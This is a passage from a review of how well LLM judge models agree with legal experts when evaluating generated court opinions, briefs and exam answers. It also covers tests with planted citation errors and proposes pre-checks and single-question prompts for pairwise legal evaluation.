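*AppellateGen* reports agreement between a judge model and legal experts on four criteria. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored generated appeal judgments from 0 to 5 on each criterion, and four legal experts reviewed 50 cases. The Spearman correlations were 0.770 for the verdict, 0.710 for logical reasoning, 0.630 for the application of law and 0.453 for the facts. With 50 cases, the correlation for the facts has a 95% interval of roughly 0.20 to 0.65.

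The highest correlation is for the verdict, the criterion that needs the least legal judgment. Under the prompt, the judge model must give 0 for the verdict whenever the generated judgment affirms a decision that the real court reversed, or the other way round. Any two raters who know the real outcome and follow this rule will give the same zeros. The correlations for logic and law are more informative because no such rule fixes those marks, and both are fairly high. On the simple classification of affirming or reversing, however, kappa was only 0.452. If half the cases fell each way, that would mean agreement on about 73% of them. The validation does not include a figure for how well the four experts agreed with one another, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining disagreement is due to the judge model.

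Agreement can also vary between legal tasks. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from LegalChainReasoner's, tested three judge models before choosing one for *PLAWBENCH*, a benchmark of Chinese legal practice. Three legal experts graded each response in a sample of at least 10% of the questions from each legal domain, and the models graded the same responses using detailed rubrics. The table gives the Pearson correlations between the models' grades and the experts' grades.

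| Judge model | Case analysis | Document drafting | Client consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.814 | 0.710 | 0.469 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.614 | 0.749 | 0.847 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview | 0.809 | 0.715 | 0.861 |

GPT-5.1 agreed with the experts best on case analysis and worst, by a wide margin, on consultation, where a good response asks the client for missing facts. A researcher who checked it only on case analysis would have missed this weakness. Drafting is the task closest to evaluating court opinions, and its agreement figures are similar for all three models. Those figures may rest on few documents, since only 40 of the benchmark's 850 questions involve drafting.

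### American legal research and briefs

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable comparison of judge models with practising lawyers. Attorneys wrote 413 questions on US law, each with a reference answer and a rubric of yes-or-no items that a correct answer must satisfy. Three attorneys and three judge models then checked 341 rubric items across 45 answers by AI systems to 15 of the questions.

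| Rater | Compared with | Agreement (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Majority of attorneys | 87.4 | 0.715 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Majority of attorneys | 87.4 | 0.726 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Majority of attorneys | 86.5 | 0.708 |
| Attorneys | One another | 83.4 | 0.644 |

The judge models have higher agreement rates than the attorneys, but the second column shows that they were compared with a majority of three attorneys, which makes fewer mistakes than one attorney does and is therefore easier to agree with. If each attorney is right on 91% of the items and their errors are independent, two attorneys agree on about 84% of items, close to the real figure. The majority is right on about 98%, and a fourth attorney of the same skill would agree with it on about 89%. The judge models agreed with it on 86.5% to 87.4%, so on these assumptions they did nearly as well as another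 attorney would have.

The apparent advantage also disappears for whole answers. An answer passes only if it satisfies every item in its rubric. GPT-5.4 matched the attorneys' majority verdict on 86.7% of answers (κ = 0.710), compared with the attorneys' own baseline of 87.9% (κ = 0.735). The difference is about half an answer out of 45.

Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 as their judge because its errors were the most balanced. It wrongly passed 5.6% of items and wrongly failed 7.0%, while the other two models wrongly failed items about three times as often as they wrongly passed them. The researchers also checked for self-preference and found that each judge agreed least with the attorneys on answers from its own developer's models.

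These results are good, but the attorneys had already made the task much easier. Whoever writes the rubric decides which rule governs the question, which exceptions matter and which authorities a correct answer needs, so the judge model only has to check whether the answer contains them. If a judge model were simply told to prefer the legally sounder of two opinions on Chen, it would have to work out the sentencing range itself.

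*BriefMe* offers much weaker support for its judge. OpenAI's o3-mini rated section headings for US Supreme Court briefs from 1 to 5, and the researchers recruited experts to do the same. The experts reached little consensus, and some gave such generic reasons that the researchers suspected them of using AI. One of the researchers, who had a relevant background, therefore scored the quality of all the ratings after the team had shuffled them and paraphrased the reasons. On the two tasks, this researcher gave o3-mini's ratings average scores of 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5, compared with 2.4 to 4.2 and 3.1 to 4.3 for the individual experts. Careless experts can make an expert check very unreliable, but one person's opinion of a judge model built by their own team can't replace agreement with independent lawyers.

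### German exam answers

*BenGER* compares a judge model with graders on a validation set of 45 solutions to 15 exam cases in German law. For each case, one person wrote a solution unaided, another wrote one with AI assistance, and a language model wrote the third. Each solution received three blind reviews from a pool of five graders. GPT-5.4-mini marked the same solutions out of 100, using a reference solution and the same rubric as the graders.

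The judge model's marks had a Pearson correlation of 0.76 with the average of the three human graders' marks, and a kappa of 0.60 on whether a solution passed. Its marks differed from the graders' average by 10.8 points on average, and were not generally too high or too low. The graders' highest and lowest marks for a solution were 23.9 points apart on average. If their marks are roughly normally distributed, a fourth grader would differ from the average of the three by about 13 points on average. The judge model was therefore probably at least as close to the graders' average as a fourth grader would have been.

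It did less well on the solutions written by a language model, with a correlation of 0.64. There were only 15 of these, so the drop could be chance, but a stricter test also indicated weaker performance on them. Calderon and colleagues devised this test, which checks, for each human grader, whether the judge model matches the remaining graders about as well as that person does, with some allowance in the model's favour. The judge model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the graders.

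On the human-written solutions, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded against three of the five graders, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro against two, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.5-397B against one at most. On the model-written solutions, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate fell to zero, and the other five models' rates also fell. The samples are very small, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.4-mini's 60% success rate on human-written work runs from 15% to 95%. But the drop is worrying for pairwise evaluation, which usually compares two texts written by language models.

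### Cases from the European Court of Human Rights

The least favourable result comes from Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*. They gave GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 recent freedom-of-expression cases and had it assess whether the state had violated the European Convention on Human Rights. They used three prompts: one with only basic instructions, one with an expert's step-by-step plan, and one based on the court's own guide to the case law.

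The human raters were three senior law students trained in the court's case law and supervised by an expert. They saw two generated assessments side by side, along with the court's own. For each of the four steps in the legal test, they recorded whether the step was present and rated how comprehensive it was from 1 to 5. They also rated how concise each assessment was. Three judge models followed the same procedure. The table gives the Spearman correlations between their ratings and the students' average.

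| Judge model | Comprehensiveness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

The judge models agreed with one another on comprehensiveness much more than the students did. Raina and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but allows more than two raters and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Alpha was 0.41 for the models and 0.09 for the students. The researchers conclude that the models follow a pattern of their own rather than human judgment. On conciseness, though, the models agreed no better than the students did (0.08 for the models and 0.11 for the students).

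The students' low alpha exaggerates how much they disagreed. Their comprehensiveness marks were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but alpha discounts the agreement expected by chance, which was high because nearly all the marks were 4s and 5s. The effect is even clearer for whether a step was present, where the students gave the same answer 97% of the time. A version of kappa for several raters was still only 0.14, because almost every step was present in almost every assessment.

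The study also found almost no relation between the quality of the reasoning and whether the court's decision was predicted correctly. Across 60 assessments, the correlation between comprehensiveness and a correct prediction was 0.08. The average mark was 4.27 when the prediction was right and 4.20 when it was wrong. A program that always predicted a violation would have been right in 77% of the cases, and GPT-5.4 was right in 77% to 82%, depending on the prompt. A researcher therefore can't judge the reasoning by checking only whether the outcome matches the court's. An opinion that gives Chen the same 42 months as the court may have reached that figure by bad reasoning or by following the most common outcome.

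### How disagreement among experts limits the result

Disagreement among lawyers limits how closely a judge model can agree with them. In *JudgmentBench*, the direct legal test of pairwise judgment, lawyers chose the text intended to be better in 67% of comparisons, so a model that always chose that text would have matched an individual lawyer's choice only 67% of the time.

For correlations, the limit follows from a standard formula in the theory of testing:

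observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the model's marks × reliability of the experts' marks)

Reliability here runs from 0 for marks that are pure noise to 1 for marks without any. The true correlation and the model's reliability can't exceed 1, so the observed correlation can't exceed the square root of the experts' reliability. Averaging several experts raises that reliability. If one expert's marks have reliability r, the average of k experts has

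kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If we take the alpha of 0.09 as a rough estimate of one student's reliability, the average of three students has a reliability of 0.27/1.18, or about 0.23. A judge model that scored every assessment at its true quality would therefore correlate with the students' average at only about 0.48, the square root of that reliability. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is about two-thirds of this limit, so it looks much better than the raw figure suggests. Claude Opus 4.7's 0.16 is a third of the limit and still looks weak.

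In *BenGER*, the graders' average had a reliability of 0.84, which limits a judge model's correlation with it to about 0.92. The judge model reached 0.76, about five-sixths of that limit. The best judge models in the two studies differ far more in their raw correlations than in how close they came to their limits.

The formula assumes that the experts' disagreements are random errors, unrelated to the model's own. If both the model and the experts rate longer texts higher, the observed correlation can exceed the limit even if the model is no better at assessing the law. Some disagreement among lawyers comes from different standards rather than error. One reader may think that an opinion must discuss every mitigating circumstance, while another is content with the decisive one, and the average of their marks represents neither view.

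A study with one expert per text cannot separate the judge model's mistakes from the expert's. More graders would help, but graders often disagree about the same legal answer. *BenGER* cites an experiment by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' exams in German law on a scale of 0 to 18. The highest and lowest marks for the same answer were 6.47 points apart on average, and only 42% of the marks fell within one point of the answer's average.

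### When judge models agree with one another

Judge models cost less than lawyers, so some studies report how well several judge models agree with one another. *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models on recent Brazilian exams for judicial posts. The 74 questions include 16 exercises that require a complete civil or criminal judgment. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.5 scored the answers from 0 to 10 using the examiners' official rubrics.

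The study measures the four judges' agreement with Kendall's W:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of judges and n is the number of systems they rank. Adding up the ranks each system received gives its total, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. The totals are furthest apart when every judge gives the same order, which makes W 1, and similar when the orders have nothing in common, which makes W close to 0. For the four judges, W was 0.984.

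The judges could agree on a ranking more easily because the systems differed greatly in ability, with average marks from 1.82 to 6.97, and because all the judges had the same rubrics. More importantly, W is calculated without any marks from lawyers, so it measures reliability, not validity. Models that learned from much of the same text can easily make the same error about the law.

Pires and colleagues acknowledge that "agreement is not the same as correctness" and propose having people check a sample. In one useful test, they gave GPT-5.2 the official rubrics and had it answer all 74 questions. The judges gave these answers an average score of 9.957, so they can recognise an answer that contains what the rubric requires. The test does not show how they score an answer that uses the right words but misapplies the doctrine, or a sound argument that the examiners did not foresee.

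High agreement among judge models is still somewhat useful because it means that replacing one of these judges with another would hardly change the ranking. In *BenGER*, five alternative judges ranked 12 systems, and their rankings had correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 with the main judge's ranking. Low agreement would mean that at least some of the judges were wrong, but judges that agree could still all be wrong in the same way.

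### Ranking systems and judging single documents

A judge model that often misjudges single documents can still be good at ranking the systems that wrote them. Suppose system A's opinions are all half a point better than system B's, and the judge model's marks have a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On a single case, the model gives A's opinion the higher mark only 59% of the time. Over 200 cases, its average mark for A is higher than its average for B more than 99.9% of the time, because the errors mostly cancel out.

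The human rights study shows the same contrast in real data. The judge models' marks for individual assessments correlated only weakly with the students' marks. Yet all three models and all three students ranked the three prompts in the same order, with the expert's plan first and the basic instructions last. The average gain in comprehensiveness from the expert's plan was also almost the same, at 0.50 points for the students and 0.52 for the models.

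The system-level results in *CaseGen* are relevant to researchers who want to know which of several systems writes better. But they cover only three systems, which may differ so clearly that even a crude judge would rank them correctly. The differences may be just as clear in rankings that run from small open models to the strongest commercial ones. Developers often need to compare two versions of one system, which is harder.

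Averaging a judge model's verdicts over 200 cases reduces random errors but not biases, such as a preference for citations, so it can make a wrong ranking look more certain. Even a judge model that agreed with lawyers about past systems can make this mistake when a new system writes in a style the earlier ones did not use.

A court or law firm checking a single draft needs the judge model to agree with lawyers on the document as a whole. The evidence for agreement at that level is more limited. The most relevant results are the whole-answer verdicts in *Legal Research Bench* and the pass-or-fail verdicts in *BenGER*, both of which depended on a detailed rubric. Even GPT-5.4, with 86.7% agreement on whole answers, disagreed on about one in eight.

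### How much carries over to pairwise verdicts

All of these legal studies except *JudgmentBench* test absolute scoring. They give only indirect evidence of whether a judge model that sees two opinions together picks the same winner as a lawyer, because the opinion with the higher mark may not be the one preferred in a direct comparison. The human rights study came closest to direct comparison, since its students and models saw two assessments side by side, but they gave each one its own marks.

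The formats also differ in how much guidance the judge model gets. In nearly all of these studies, the model received a reference text, a rubric, or both. When Shi and colleagues compared Chinese criminal opinions, they gave the model the court's opinion but asked only which text was "better-generated". High agreement on yes-or-no items is little evidence that a model's answer to such a vague question is reliable.

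In an early pairwise test with specialists outside law, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had registered dietitians and clinical psychologists compare pairs of model-written answers in their own fields (*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs in Expert Knowledge Tasks*). The experts and the judge model agreed on the better answer 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health. If the two answers in a pair were equally likely to win, these figures would correspond to kappas of about 0.36 and 0.28. Both agreement rates are well below the 85% that Zheng and colleagues found between GPT-4 and people on general chat questions, although that figure leaves out ties and inconsistent verdicts. Agreement also varied with the aspect of the answer the experts were asked about. Specialist knowledge probably makes agreement harder to reach, but these results may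 not hold for law or for current judge models, which are much stronger than those of 2024.

Studies have compared many judge models with legal experts. These include OpenAI's GPT-4o, o3-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.0 and 3.1 Pro, and several DeepSeek and Qwen models. *JudgmentBench* adds Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. None of these studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. These newer models may well judge legal text better, but a researcher should not assume so. In PLawBench, GPT-5.1 agreed with the experts on client consultations far less than Qwen3-Max did, even though GPT-5.1 was a leading model at the time.

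## Can a judge model detect faulty logic or wrong law?

A judge model can agree with lawyers on most texts and still miss one kind of error, especially if few of the texts contain it. To find an error, the model first needs the relevant information. The table lists the main checks for a criminal opinion.

| Check | What the judge model needs |
|---|---|
| Do the parts agree, and do the reasons support the sentence? | Mostly the opinion itself |
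| Are the stated facts those of the case? | The facts the court found |
| Does the cited provision set the stated range? | The provision in force at the relevant date and place |
| Does another provision change that range? | The rest of the statute |
| Does a cited case exist? | A legal database |
| Does the cited case support the point? | The cited passage |

The first check concerns logical consistency, and the others concern legal soundness. The law a model learned in training can also be out of date. South Korea reorganised its fire-safety codes in 2022. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Case Law* that models trained on older material, such as GPT-4o, often produce obsolete standards.

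### One robbery, two sentences

Shi and colleagues print several generated opinions for a real robbery case. On the night of 2 January 2012, the defendant and two other people drove to a petrol station, masked and carrying knives and tools. They threatened the staff and took just over 300 yuan. A few hours later they robbed a second station in the same way and took just over 1,000 yuan. The court sentenced the defendant to 42 months, treating the weapons as a reason for a heavier sentence and the defendant's admission of guilt in court as a reason for a lighter one.

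The BART system's opinion imposes a sentence of 30 months. It describes the defendant as an accomplice who played a minor role and should therefore receive a reduced punishment, and says the defendant confessed after arrest. LegalChainReasoner's opinion imposes 48 months. It mentions the admission of guilt in court but does not call the defendant an accomplice. Shi and colleagues approve of the 48-month opinion and fault the 30-month one because its sentence is below the statutory minimum of 36 months and, in their view, inconsistent with the opinion's reasoning.

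Suppose a judge model is given only these two texts. Each gives a reason for leniency and then a fairly low sentence, and neither plainly contradicts itself. Unless the model has learned the sentencing range, it has no legal basis for choosing between them. It might even choose the 30-month opinion, which gives more reasons and cites five articles of the Criminal Law instead of one.

The court's opinion gives the model two reasons to choose the 48-month opinion. The court's sentence was 42 months, which is closer to 48 than to 30. The court also cites Article 25, on joint crimes, but not Article 27, on accomplices, which suggests that it did not regard the defendant as an accomplice. The model still can't determine whether either the 48-month or the 30-month sentence is lawful.

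Article 263 appears to settle the question. It sets a range of three to ten years for ordinary robbery, according to the National People's Congress's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), an English text of the statute. The 48-month sentence is within that range, and the 30-month sentence is six months below it.

But other articles can allow a sentence below that minimum. Under Article 27, an accomplice must receive a "lighter or mitigated punishment" or none at all. Under Articles 62 and 63, a lighter punishment stays within the statutory range and a mitigated one goes below it. A court that found a robber to be an accomplice could therefore lawfully impose 30 months. The confession would not normally be enough, because Article 67 usually allows only a lighter punishment for a confession after arrest. The generated opinion calls the defendant an accomplice, cites Article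 27 and reduces the sentence, so its conclusion follows from its reasons. Even checking this consistency requires knowing what the law means by a mitigated punishment.

The low sentence in the 30-month opinion seems to rest on an invented finding that the defendant played a smaller part than the others. The facts describe three people who arrived together, armed and masked, and do not give the defendant a lesser role. A judge model would need both the facts of the case and the statute to detect this error, and the prompt that Shi and colleagues used contained neither.

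A model that checked only the sentencing range would pick the better opinion here for the wrong reason. In a case where the defendant had only kept watch outside, the same check could lead the model to reject a lawful sentence.

A range check can also fail by applying the wrong range. Article 263 sets a ten-year minimum in eight circumstances, including committing robbery "several times". Another generated opinion cites the item containing this circumstance and imposes that minimum, 120 months. The court imposed 42 months without citing any ground for going below a range, so it evidently did not count robbing two petrol stations as "several" robberies. A program that did would reject both the 48-month opinion and the court's own. Article 263 does not define "several", so the model would also have to apply the courts' interpretation of it.

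The English text includes amendments made in 2015, 2017 and 2020, all after the robbery, so a complete check would also have to confirm the wording of each article in January 2012.

### When the judge model has only part of the law

A judge model that receives Article 263 without Articles 27, 62 and 63 should detect that it can't determine whether 30 months is lawful. Chae and colleagues tested a similar ability with 3,395 multiple-choice questions on Korean fire-safety law. They had GPT-4o write each question from two linked provisions so that answering it would require both. For example, one question is about how to measure a floor area, and the first provision relies on the second to define "floor area".

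When given both provisions, GPT-4o answered 85.2% of the questions correctly. When it was given only the first, the correct answer was "cannot be determined", which it chose 72.1% of the time. In the other 27.9% of cases, it picked a definite answer that the provision did not support. Four open models from the Qwen, Exaone and HyperClovaX families chose "cannot be determined" only 43% to 54% of the time.

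After further training on legal text, two Qwen models answered more questions correctly when they had both provisions but recognised a missing provision less often.

The models answered these exam questions rather than judging other texts, and they are no longer current. Still, a pairwise prompt gives a judge model even less opportunity to indicate that it lacks the relevant legal knowledge, since a tie means that the texts are equally good, not that the model can't determine which is better.

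### Likeness to the court's opinion

A reference opinion is a convenient substitute for the statute and the facts. But unlike the solution to a mathematics question, it shows only one of several acceptable results. The sentencing range for ordinary robbery contains 85 terms in whole months. Not all would suit this case, but 48 months is not a legal error merely because the court chose 42.

A bad opinion can also look good because its sentence is close to the court's. The oldest system in the study, AttS2S, named the wrong defendant and convicted that person of fraud, yet its 36-month sentence was six months from the court's 42, as was LegalChainReasoner's 48-month sentence. An opinion can even match the court's result for poor reasons, as the study of European human rights cases found.

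The reference may also omit a fine, which Article 263 requires in addition to prison. The court cites Articles 52 and 53, which govern fines, but the version of its opinion that Shi and colleagues print gives only the prison term. Neither the 30-month opinion nor the 48-month one imposes a fine. A judge model would probably miss this omission when comparing them with the reference, but could detect it if given the statute.

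Chae and colleagues tested how well a judge model can grade answers against an official one. They collected 876 questions sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency, along with the agency's replies. GPT-4o received the question, the official answer and a generated answer, and had to return 1 if the generated answer was factually correct and sufficiently complete, or 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers then rated answers that GPT-4o itself had written. The table gives the percentage of answers in each category.

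| GPT-4o's verdict | Human raters: correct | Human raters: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61.2 | 0.9 |
| Incorrect | 10.8 | 27.1 |

The judge model agreed with the human raters in 88.3% of cases, a kappa of about 0.74. The two raters had a kappa of 0.88 with each other. They considered 28.0% of the answers incorrect, and the judge model rejected 97% of those (27.1% of all answers). It also rejected 15% of the answers they considered correct.

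In many of these wrongful rejections, the official answer was short and the generated one added correct detail. The judge model treated the official answer as the complete standard and marked the extra detail as a fault. Judging this way would also penalize an opinion that dealt correctly with a mitigating circumstance the court had not mentioned.

The 88.3% figure mainly shows agreement about whether an answer matches the agency's official answer. Because the raters had the official answer and the relevant provisions, most of the legal work was already done, and the researchers considered specialist legal knowledge unnecessary. Nobody tested whether GPT-4o could have found the same errors without the official answer.

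The study also includes a pairwise test, in which GPT-4o compared each generated answer with the official one. The table shows the percentage results for two of the models, without any provisions and with the correct ones.

| Model that wrote the answers | Judged correct: no provisions | Judged correct: with provisions | Preferred to official answer: no provisions | Preferred to official answer: with provisions |
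|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaone 3.5-7.8B | 14.0 | 47.3 | 15.1 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4o | 24.5 | 59.0 | 16.0 | 17.5 |

With the provisions, Exaone's share of correct answers more than tripled, but its win rate fell slightly. GPT-4o's share more than doubled, and its win rate hardly changed. Low win rates are not surprising, since a correct answer can still lose to an official one. But a researcher who saw only the win rates would have concluded that access to the law made almost no difference. Comparing two generated answers with each other might have revealed more of the improvement.

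### Breaking the judgment into parts

Several research groups have the judge model answer narrow questions instead of one overall verdict question. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* divides a long answer into "Legal Data Points", each a self-contained piece of information, and evaluates the answer without a reference. The researchers tested it on a private dataset and LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks. They report that it agreed with legal experts more closely than the other methods they tried and helped human reviewers agree with one another.

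Divided in this way, the 30-month opinion would include these statements:

- The defendant committed robbery with others.
- The defendant played a minor role.
- An accomplice should receive a reduced punishment.
- The sentence is 30 months.

A judge model with the facts and the statute could confirm the first and third statements and find no support for the second.

Checking statements separately can miss a contradiction, because a contradiction involves at least two statements. In the earlier example of Chen, the nine-year sentence and the statement that the case belongs near the bottom of the range could each pass if the model checked them separately. A method that splits an opinion into units therefore also has to check whether the units are consistent with each other.

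*Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes errors of law, such as a misread or incompletely applied rule, from errors of fact, such as an invented circumstance. In the study, GPT-4o examines each premise in a chain of legal reasoning. One call writes questions to test the premise, and another answers them from the legal material provided. For the robbery, this method would correctly place the error in the minor role rather than in the 30 months.

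Judge models can also work through a case issue by issue. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), the judge model records whether an answer addresses each legal issue and whether it reaches the right conclusion on it. To test this, the researchers had ten judge models and two groups of licensed Korean lawyers apply the same rubric. The lawyers marked answers to 44 problems. The researchers conclude that the rubric makes evaluation reliable. But someone first has to identify the issues, and an issue missing from the list can't affect the score.

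In *LP-Eval*, Xu, Lindholm and colleagues (2026) separate the form of a legal statement from its substance. They had language models write "legal propositions", general statements of what the law is, from 50 paragraphs of decisions by the Court of Justice of the European Union. Under their rubric, the evaluator first checks that the text has the parts of a legal proposition, including a norm rather than a mere fact. The evaluator then marks five qualities, including fidelity to the source, from 1 to 3 and finally gives an overall mark.

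Two experts, a final-year law student and a research assistant with a doctorate in law, evaluated 100 propositions. The researchers measured agreement using Gwet's AC1, which resembles kappa but is less distorted when nearly every text gets the same mark. The open model GPT-OSS scored 0.91 with one expert and 0.93 with the other, close to the 0.94 between the two experts. When the model gave only an overall mark, without the other steps, agreement fell to 0.85.

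The improvement supports breaking the task into parts, but the test provides little evidence about whether a judge model can detect wrong law, because the propositions contained hardly any. Their average mark for fidelity was 2.95 out of 3. Two other judge models, OLMo-3 and the legal model Saul, gave every proposition the highest mark, which would have been right most of the time. The experts gave propositions from well-known cases an average overall mark of 2.66 and those from recent cases 2.35, but GPT-OSS's marks showed no significant difference between the two groups.

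### Planting false citations

A more direct test is to introduce a known error into a sound text and see whether the judge model's verdict changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a valid judge. Its verdict should stay the same after an edit that preserves the quality being measured, and change after a small edit that alters that quality. Tests for position and length bias cover only the first condition, so a model that ignored the law entirely could pass all of them.

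Agreement with human labels does not show that a judge model can detect faulty logic or wrong law. Chen and colleagues could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public sets from the surface form of the texts alone. Baral tested whether a judge model could detect such errors by making small edits to Quebec statutes, and the model was lenient with the altered clauses.

Most of the other tests with planted legal errors concern citations. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) took 1,000 excerpts from US appellate briefs filed before 2022 and planted false citations in half of them. They invented some cases, paired the names of others with the wrong reference, and altered page numbers, quotations or descriptions of what a court decided. They also added 300 statements by language models about the main holding of a case, most of them wrong.

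The best system, GPT-5 with search tools and legal databases, found 84.4% of the false citations. Its F1 score, which combines that detection rate with the share of warnings that were correct, was only 55.0%, implying that about 41% of its warnings were correct. It reliably found invented cases and mismatched names, and it found 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misdescribed decisions, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. Checking one excerpt took an average of 15.3 steps, and some failures occurred because the system could not obtain the case or its page numbering. A judge model that makes one call without a database has much less information for checking citations.

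*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a cited source supported the point it was cited for. Each model received a paragraph from a US court opinion or brief, with one citation marked, and the text of the cited page or case, so it did not have to search for the source. Verma created three kinds of error by replacing the citation with an unrelated case, replacing it with another case from the same document, or changing only the page number. The table gives results for court opinions, in per cent. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

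| Model | Unrelated case detected | Case from same opinion detected | Wrong page detected | Valid citations rejected | Implied score in a pair differing only in the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 91.6 | 60.6 | 34.9 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 99.8 | 90.3 | 59.8 | 13.1 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.8 | 93.0 | 44.3 | 7.7 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2 | 81.2 | 36.5 | 4.1 | 66 |
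| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 88.5 | 56.3 | 11.0 | 73 |

The models nearly always noticed when a citation pointed to an unrelated case, but they often missed citations to the wrong page. They tended to accept a page because it dealt with the same topic, even if it did not support the point. GPT-4o detected the most wrong pages but also rejected more than a third of the valid citations. Telling the models to check that the cited page supported the point raised detection by 10 to 28 points on court opinions, but it also made them reject more valid citations.

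Some of the models' apparent misses may not be errors, because a neighbouring page can support the same point. Three legal analysts checked a small sample and agreed with Verma's labels 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs. The test covers only citations to cases, not to statutes such as Article 263.

These figures allow a rough estimate for pairwise comparison. Suppose two opinions are identical except that one cites the wrong page. A judge model checks each citation separately, prefers the opinion whose citation it accepts, and declares a tie if it accepts or rejects both. If a tie counts as half a point, then

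score = (1 + detection rate − rejection rate for valid citations) / 2

For GPT-5.4 this is (1 + 0.598 − 0.131)/2, or about 73%, compared with 50% for guessing. Across all 14 model set-ups Verma tested, the score ranges from 58% to 74%. Seeing the two opinions together might help, because the model could notice that the page numbers differ. But in a real comparison, hundreds of other words would also differ, and the prompt would rarely include the cited pages.

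*When Citations Mislead?* (2026) provides more than 3,000 legal claims, each labeled as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the cited source. Contradiction is usually a more serious error than citing a source that does not address the claim, but a yes-or-no check for support treats the two the same.

### Errors that researchers have yet to plant

In all of these tests, a model checks or marks one text at a time. No researchers are known to have planted a wrong provision, a false citation or a contradiction in one of two court opinions and measured how often a judge model preferred the sound one. Such experiments may exist, but the studies that report pairwise scores for generated opinions do not cite any.

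The gap in evidence is widest for logic. A contradiction should be easier to detect than wrong law, because it can mostly be found from the text itself, but no test with planted contradictions in legal opinions was found either. The closest evidence comes from the Polish procurement exam. Karp and colleagues gave GPT-4o the generated judgments, the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. Its marks for style and language were broadly similar to the exam committee's. The marks differed most on the use of legal provisions and the flow of the argument. GPT-4o rated both very highly and overlooked many of the legal and logical weaknesses that the committee had listed.

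GPT-4o was too strict with short answers about fire safety and too lenient with these long judgments, although it had an official solution both times. This is possibly because a short answer contains one or two claims, which a model can compare directly with the solution. A judgment connects many claims and can repeat much of the right material while drawing the wrong conclusion from it. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones may follow a long argument much better. Testing them with planted contradictions would show whether they do.

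## How should a pairwise evaluation of legal text be run and reported?

Judge models can miss an unlawful sentence or a false citation, so researchers should check for these errors before running comparisons. The judge model can then compare the texts on questions a simple check can't settle, such as how well the reasons support the result.

### Checking the law before the comparison

Shi and colleagues used a program to check whether each generated opinion named the right defendant, whether it described the same legal situation as the court's opinion, and whether its sentence fell within the range for the situation it described. BART's opinions passed the sentencing check only 12.2% of the time, but the judge model picked BART's opinion in 29.0% of cases in the comparison that included Llama-3.2-3B. If both figures cover the same cases, more than half of the BART opinions it picked had failed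 the sentencing check.

The results on a second, harder test set of 100 cases are similar. BART's sentences differed from the court's by 62.5 months on average, compared with 25.0 months for Llama with LegalChainReasoner. The judge model still picked BART's opinion in 35 cases and LegalChainReasoner's in 32.

A program like this can also be wrong, for example if it doesn't account for the rule that an accomplice may receive less than the usual minimum. A lawyer should therefore review a sample of the failures it reports.

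Other Chinese projects offer further checks. *JuDGE* (2025) drew on consultations with law students, legal scholars and judges to choose four measures: the penalty, the offence, the cited provisions and the similarity to the real judgment. *ChJGBench* (2026) covers 3,462 judgments and adds separate criteria for criminal, civil and administrative cases. *JuDGE* compares each penalty with the one the court imposed, but a test of legal soundness should compare it with the statute.

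Citations need two checks. The first uses a legal database to check whether the case exists and whether its name matches its reference. In the second, a person or another model reads the cited page, because the models tested in *Is this Citation on Point?* often accepted citations to the right case but the wrong page.

Researchers should report the results of these checks separately from the win rate. Suppose systems A and B each write an opinion in 100 cases. Both opinions pass the checks in 60 cases, only A's passes in 25, only B's passes in 5, and neither passes in 10. The judge model compares the 60 pairs in which both pass and prefers B's opinion in 36 of them. B's win rate on those pairs is 60%, but if an opinion that fails a check automatically loses to one that passes, A leads by 49 cases to 41. The win rate describes the quality of the writing and reasoning in opinions that pass,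 while the case totals also reflect how often each system gets the law right.

### One question at a time

For the remaining pairs, the researcher should ask about one property at a time and supply what the model needs to judge it. A question about logical consistency needs little more than the two opinions. For legal soundness, the prompt should also contain the facts and every relevant provision in force at the time. For Chen's case, the two questions might be:

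> Consistency: In which opinion does the sentence follow better from the stated reasons?
>
> Soundness: Which opinion applies the provisions below more accurately to the facts below?
>
> Answer "1", "2", "equally sound" or "both unsound".

For the consistency question, "sound" would mean free of contradictions. The model can also analyse each opinion separately before comparing them, as in PREPAIR.

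### A prompt written for transactional documents

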